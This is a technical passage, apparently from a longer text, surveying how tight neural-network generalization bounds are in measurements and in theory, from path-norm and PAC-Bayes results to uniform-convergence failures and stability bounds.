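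## How tight the bounds are, in measurements and in theory

A bound explains a trained network's low test error only if the bound is also low. Some researchers have computed the bounds for trained networks to check this, and others have asked whether any bound of a given kind could be low enough.

### Path-norm bounds on MNIST

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 600 hidden neurons to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They used stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss with 55,000 training images, and computed the path-norm bound, measuring each weight vector by the sum of its absolute values. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the complexity term is about 0.093 times the path norm divided by the ramp threshold $\theta$, so the bound is vacuous once the path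 norm exceeds about $11\theta$.

They made two choices that favoured the bound. They started from weights 400 times smaller than the usual random ones, which give this network a path norm of about 390 before training. They also picked the best threshold after training, without adding the correction that this choice requires. Still, the bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass over the data, before the training error had dropped much below 50%. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. Penalizing the path norm brought the bound below 1 only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at about 20% or 30%. Even then, the bound was no better than guessing.

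Dziugaite and Roy got better numbers from a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a random network that draws fresh weights from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. Fix another distribution $P$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\,\|\,e) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},$$

where $\hat e$ and $e$ are the random network's training and test error rates, KL measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and kl is the same measure for two coins that land heads with probabilities $\hat e$ and $e$. They used bell-shaped distributions, with $P$ centred on the starting weights $w_0$ and $Q$ centred close to the trained weights $w$. The KL term then contains $\|w - w_0\|^2$ divided by twice the variance of $P$, so this bound also depends on the distance from initialisation.

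For the 600-neuron network, the KL term was 5,144 and the random network's training error was 2.8%, which gives a bound of 16.1% on its test error. The measured test error was 3.4%. Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%. The bound was vacuous for random labels, as it should be. The guarantee covers only the random network. The original network's test error was 1.8%.

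Later norm-based bounds are tighter in some settings. The 2026 path-norm bound of Lei and Xie stays below 1 for two-layer networks of up to 262,144 neurons on two-class problems. For deep networks, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, still describe norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins". They point to a PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks that uses Frobenius norms without a factor of the width and is non-vacuous in various cases. It covers only the GELU and error function activations, and known ways of converting such a bound to one for a single fixed network reintroduce a factor of the width.

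Valle-Pérez and Louis derived a PAC-Bayes bound from the probability that a random network fits the training labels. They computed it for 19 architectures on five image datasets, in more than 1,000 experiments. The bound was non-vacuous and followed the test error well across datasets, architectures and sample sizes, but it did not capture the effects of width or choice of optimiser.

### Ranking thousands of networks

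A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly, since a constant that is too large doesn't change the order. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest that relied on this, requiring a measure that compares models rather than a valid bound.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and every combination of three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained each of the resulting 2,187 networks until its training loss was about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not decide the ranking.

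They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is 1 if the measure orders the networks exactly as the generalisation gap does, $-1$ if it reverses the order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If there are no ties, the measure orders a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs correctly. They also computed $\tau$ within groups of networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results.

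| Measure | $\tau$, all networks | $\tau$, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from the product of spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from initialisation (Frobenius) | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Depth alone | 0.36 | 0.11 |
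| True gap plus noise of 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The path norm ordered about 69% of pairs correctly and the spectral bound only 23%, so reversing the spectral bound's sign would have improved its score. Sharpness, which did best, measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%. Scores in the first column can be misleading, as the row for depth shows. A measure that uses only a network's depth, and guesses when the depths are equal, scores nearly as well as the path norm in that column, but much worse when only one setting changes at a time.

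Dropout explains part of the failure of the norms. Stronger dropout usually reduces the gap, but in these experiments it also increased most norms. When only dropout varied, the correlation between the gap and the distance from initialisation was −0.83. This is consistent with Lei and Xie's gains from measuring distance from initialisation, because their change lowers the value of a bound on a given network, while the ranking test compares networks trained in different ways.

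*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined the worst case, because an average can hide consistent failures. The study compared pairs of settings that differed in only one of learning rate, depth, width, sample size or dataset. It used ten trained networks per setting, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each pair, it recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap, with 1.6 million evaluations across 24 measures.

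Every measure had at least one pair of settings on which it was wrong every time. The path norm again did well on average, while the spectral measures did badly. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. The effect of width was hard to test because the gap barely changed with it, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons stood out from the noise. When the sample size grew, most measures fell as they should, but some Frobenius-norm bounds rose, mostly for networks of depth 2 and width 8.

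### Bounds that rise while the test error falls

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, had found the same problem in larger networks. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that runs with different sample sizes were comparable.

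As the sample size $n$ grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from initialisation grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew like $n$. Two spectral-norm bounds from 2017 and 2018, which multiply norms like these and divide by $\sqrt n$, rose at least like $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as many examples, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8.

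A bound for a two-layer network may contain only one such norm. If that norm grows like $n^{0.4}$, the bound falls only like $n^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples. Label noise also makes norms grow, as the section on faster rates showed for linear regression, but Nagarajan and Kolter found the growth without adding label noise.

They also tested whether the trained networks gather around some point other than the starting weights, since measuring the distance from that point would then help. But the distance between networks trained from the same start on two independent samples grew in much the same way, so no choice of centre removes the problem. The distance from initialisation also grew when they trained on the squared loss. The bounds improved with larger batches.

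### A problem on which every uniform bound fails

A norm limit may poorly describe the networks that training returns. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the smallest class that a uniform bound could use. For a collection $\mathcal S$ of samples that has probability at least $1-\delta$, this class contains only the classifiers that training returns on samples in $\mathcal S$. The tightest uniform bound is the smallest number that limits $|L_D(h) - L_S(h)|$ for all these classifiers $h$ and all samples $S$ in $\mathcal S$ at once, minimized over the choice of $\mathcal S$.

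Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part $2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. It also has a Gaussian noise part with $D$ coordinates, each with variance $32/D$, so the squared length of the noise is about 32. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase $y\,h(x)$. The weights on the signal are then $2nu$, and the weights on the noise are the sum of all training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

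Take 10,000 examples and 10 million noise coordinates.

- On a new example, the signal contributes $2nu \cdot 2u = 4$ to the margin. The new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the training noise and adds a random term with standard deviation about 1. The test error is about 0.004%.
- On a training example, the noise vector also meets its own copy in the weights, which adds 32. The margin is about 36.
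- Now reverse the noise part of every training example and keep the signal and the label. The margin becomes about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. Each falls outside $\mathcal S$ with probability at most $\delta$, so both fall inside with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. For $\delta \le 1/4$, there is therefore a sample $S$ such that $S$ and $S'$ are both in $\mathcal S$, and training on $S$ gives a classifier with test error at most $\epsilon$ that misclassifies every point in $S'$. The uniform bound must hold for this classifier on $S'$, where its training error is 1, so the bound is at least $1-\epsilon$ for any $\mathcal S$.

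The usual norm bound fails because its complexity term is about 1.9 at every sample size. The weights have length about $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the term is $2 \cdot 6 \cdot 5.7/36 \approx 1.9$. The argument about reversed samples shows that no sharper description of the trained weights could fix this.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons. Each class lay on its own sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained the network on $n$ examples, with $n$ between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell like $1/\sqrt n$. They then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new points have the same distribution as the old ones, but the network misclassified all of them, because its decision boundary lies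 between the spheres almost everywhere but bends around each training point. Only experiments show the failure for this network. The proof covers only the linear classifier and an infinitely wide network with frozen hidden weights.

### What the construction assumes

The argument needs a two-sided bound, because the training error on the reversed sample is higher than the test error, which doesn't conflict with an upper bound on the test error. Every classifier in this class has test error at most $\epsilon$, so a bound on $L_D - L_S$ alone would be at most $\epsilon$, but that reasoning uses the test error it is supposed to bound. The argument still applies to the Rademacher theorem, because the complexity of a class stays the same if every loss changes sign, so the number that limits $L_D - L_S$ also limits $L_S - L_D$. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation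 in their examples.

The training procedures include no penalty on the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter, and later the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, leave open whether uniform bounds work with weight decay. The experiments of E, Ma and Wu give some reason to think they might, since an explicit penalty kept the path norm small even in wide networks.

The linear example also needs many more noise coordinates than training points, and its signal weakens as the sample grows, but neither is true of the example with two spheres. Both examples show that uniform bounds can fail on some problems, but not how often they fail on photographs or text. The MNIST measurements are suggestive on that question but not conclusive.

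The result is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if training and test errors converge uniformly over the class. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains that learnability requires success on every distribution, whereas the construction concerns one procedure on one distribution, where training can succeed without uniform convergence.

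Nagarajan and Kolter suggest stability as an alternative, and the linear example supports this. By the exchange identity, the expected gap equals the average rise in the loss on a training example when we replace that example before training. Here the replacement lowers the margin on that example from about 36 to about 4. The ramp loss with threshold 1 is zero at both values, and with the numbers above, the lower margin falls below 1 with probability about 0.0015. The expected gap is therefore at most about 0.0015. Uniform stability still fails because it covers all inputs, however unlikely, including those whose noise is large and lines up with the replaced example, where the loss can go from 0 to 1.

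### Limits on bounds of any kind

Nagarajan and Kolter's construction concerns uniform bounds. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether any formula could give tight bounds in the overparameterised setting. They call a setting overparameterised when the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn every distribution under consideration.

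Their first main result concerns bounds that use only the training data and the trained network. If the networks can shatter $d$ points and the sample has $n \le d/2$ examples, no such bound reliably estimates the test error to within $(d-n)/(4d)$, which is 1/8 for $n = d/2$ and approaches 1/4 for much smaller samples. Each such bound fails for roughly half of all pairs of a distribution and an algorithm that fits the data.

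Suppose we draw 30,000 training examples from a set of 60,000 images, so that at least half of the images remain unseen, and an algorithm returns a labelling $h$ that fits the sample. If $h$ is the true labelling, the test error is zero. But the true labelling could instead be a random one that agrees with $h$ on the sample and differs on about half of the unseen images, which makes the test error about 1/4 or more. A bound computed from $h$ and the sample has the same value in both cases, so it must be off by about 1/8 or more in at least one of them. A valid upper bound has to cover the second case, so it is loose in the first.

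This result implies that any such bound must be loose for many networks, but it doesn't show that the path-norm bound is loose for a particular one. Most of the random labellings in the argument are ones that only networks with a large norm can fit. By the Rademacher theorem, the bound is still tight for a network with a small enough path norm.

The other result covers bounds that also depend on the algorithm, as stability bounds do. The argument again uses two situations that produce indistinguishable samples. An algorithm that does well in one must do badly in the other, and no formula can detect which one holds. The better an algorithm performs on the problems it suits, the less reliably anyone can estimate its test error across all problems.

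Arithmetic modulo 11 gives an example. Inputs are lists of $d$ digits from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of the digits modulo 11, with unknown weights. The algorithm has $n < d$ examples and prefers functions that use only the first $n$ digits. To find one, it solves $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. For about 90% of samples, the equations have exactly one solution whatever the labels are, so the algorithm fits its training data perfectly. The test error is then zero if the true function uses only the first $n$ digits, and 10/11 otherwise, because two different weighted sums agree on only one input in eleven. Gastpar and colleagues prove that for every estimate of the test error, there is a problem of this kind on which the estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4. For comparison, choosing between 0 and 10/11 by coin toss would be wrong half of the time.

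Neural networks can represent the modulo 2 version of this problem, and stochastic gradient descent can learn some cases of it with specially designed architectures. The theorem is weaker for this version, giving an error of 0.25 with probability 0.14, or 0.32 for algorithms without random choices.

A bound can still be tight if it applies only to some distributions, because the restriction can rule out one of the two indistinguishable situations. If we assume that the true function uses only the first $n$ digits, then zero is the correct estimate for nearly every sample. For two-layer networks, we can make a similar assumption about the NTK margin. Assuming a margin of 0.1 on the whole distribution rules out the random labellings, which usually have a far smaller margin on a large sample. However, the sample alone cannot confirm that the assumption holds for inputs outside it, and if the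 assumption is false, the bound may fail.

Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every new bound for this setting state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for. They also accept that others may read the theorems differently, for example by arguing that a bound need not be tight in every case if we can compute it for the network at hand and see whether it is tight.

### Computed stability bounds

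The large comparisons tested stability only indirectly. Jiang and colleagues included the speed of training among their measures, partly because of work by Hardt, Recht and Singer. Smaller experiments, such as those of Taheri and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues in the previous two sections, computed values of the bounds. These values are closer to tests of a trend than to guarantees, because the networks are too narrow for the theorem or the computation omits part of the bound.

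A 2025 bound for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses has the same limitation. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, compare two runs that differ in one training example, as a stability proof does, but add imaginary Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to the weights. The noise blurs the small difference between the runs. For a loss of size at most $c_0$, the expected gap is then at most

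$$\text{flatness term} + \frac{c_0c_1}{n}\Big(2\sum_{s\le k}(\eta_s/\sigma_s)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\eta_s$ is the step size, $k$ the number of steps and $c_1$ a limit on how much the gradients of single examples differ. The flatness term measures how much the noise changes the loss, and is of order $\sigma^2$. Large noise increases the flatness term and small noise increases the other one. Noise of order $n^{-1/3}$ balances them and gives a rate of $n^{-2/3}$. An earlier bound of this type had the rate $(nb)^{-1/3}$ for batches of size $b$, and added up the noise over all steps.

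They computed the bound for a three-layer network on MNIST and for the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with noise of size 0.005. The new bound stayed stable during training and followed the shape of the measured gap more closely than the earlier bound, which rose steadily. It also fell as the MNIST network grew from 64 to 512 neurons per layer.

With the MNIST step size of 0.01, 60,000 examples and both constants equal to 1, the second term is at most 0.005 after 10,000 steps. But the constants are not known to be 1. Training used the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass version of the logistic loss, which has no upper bound. Xiong and colleagues set the constant that measures its spread to 1 for simplicity. The curves therefore support the trend but don't confirm the numerical value.

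The rate can also fail for long training runs. Let each example be a fair random sign $z$ and let the loss be $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2 - zw$, flattened far from zero so that it is bounded. Full-batch gradient descent from $w = 0$ ends near $+1$ if most of the training signs are positive and near $-1$ if most are negative. The training loss is then below the test loss by about the absolute value of the average sign, which is $0.8/\sqrt n$ in expectation. The number of steps this takes grows only like $\ln n$, so the formula gives order $n^{-2/3}$ up to logarithms, which is less than the true gap when $n$ is large. The stability bounds of Hardt and colleagues include a factor for runs that separate exponentially, but the formula does not. The rate $n^{-2/3}$ is therefore safe only when the number of steps stays fixed as the sample grows.

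### Bounds compared with a held-out set

None of these bounds certifies a single network nearly as tightly as a held-out set, which gives a margin of 0.012 with 10,000 examples. The best bound of Dziugaite and Roy was 16.1%, for a stochastic network with a test error of 3.4%. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of 3.4% on about 100 held-out images would give the same guarantee at the same confidence, whereas the bound used 55,000 training images.

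But a bound can predict a sample size before anyone collects the data, while a held-out set can only measure a network that already exists. If a network with path norm 5 is known to fit the problem and the inputs have length 1, the Rademacher theorem guarantees a gap below 0.1 in ramp loss with about 58,000 examples. Practitioners also make such forecasts by training on several small samples, measuring the test error on held-out data and extending the curve. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that these learning curves often follow a power law whose exponent depends mainly on the data. With the exponent of 0.43 that Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST, halving the error takes about five times as many examples. The extrapolation has no guarantee, but it is likely to be more accurate than a bound whose norm grows with the sample.

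A bound can also help explain a network's test error. Dziugaite and colleagues call a held-out estimate "essentially silent" as a theory, because it depends on every detail of the trained weights and gives no predictions about other networks. Their example is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the classes with the largest possible margin. If there are far more examples than input dimensions, the small number of dimensions is enough to explain a low test error, and the margin is irrelevant. If we then add dimensions until they outnumber the examples and the test error stays low, the number of dimensions can no longer explain it. A large margin can, because the margin bound does not contain the dimension. A held-out set would give the same low error in both cases.
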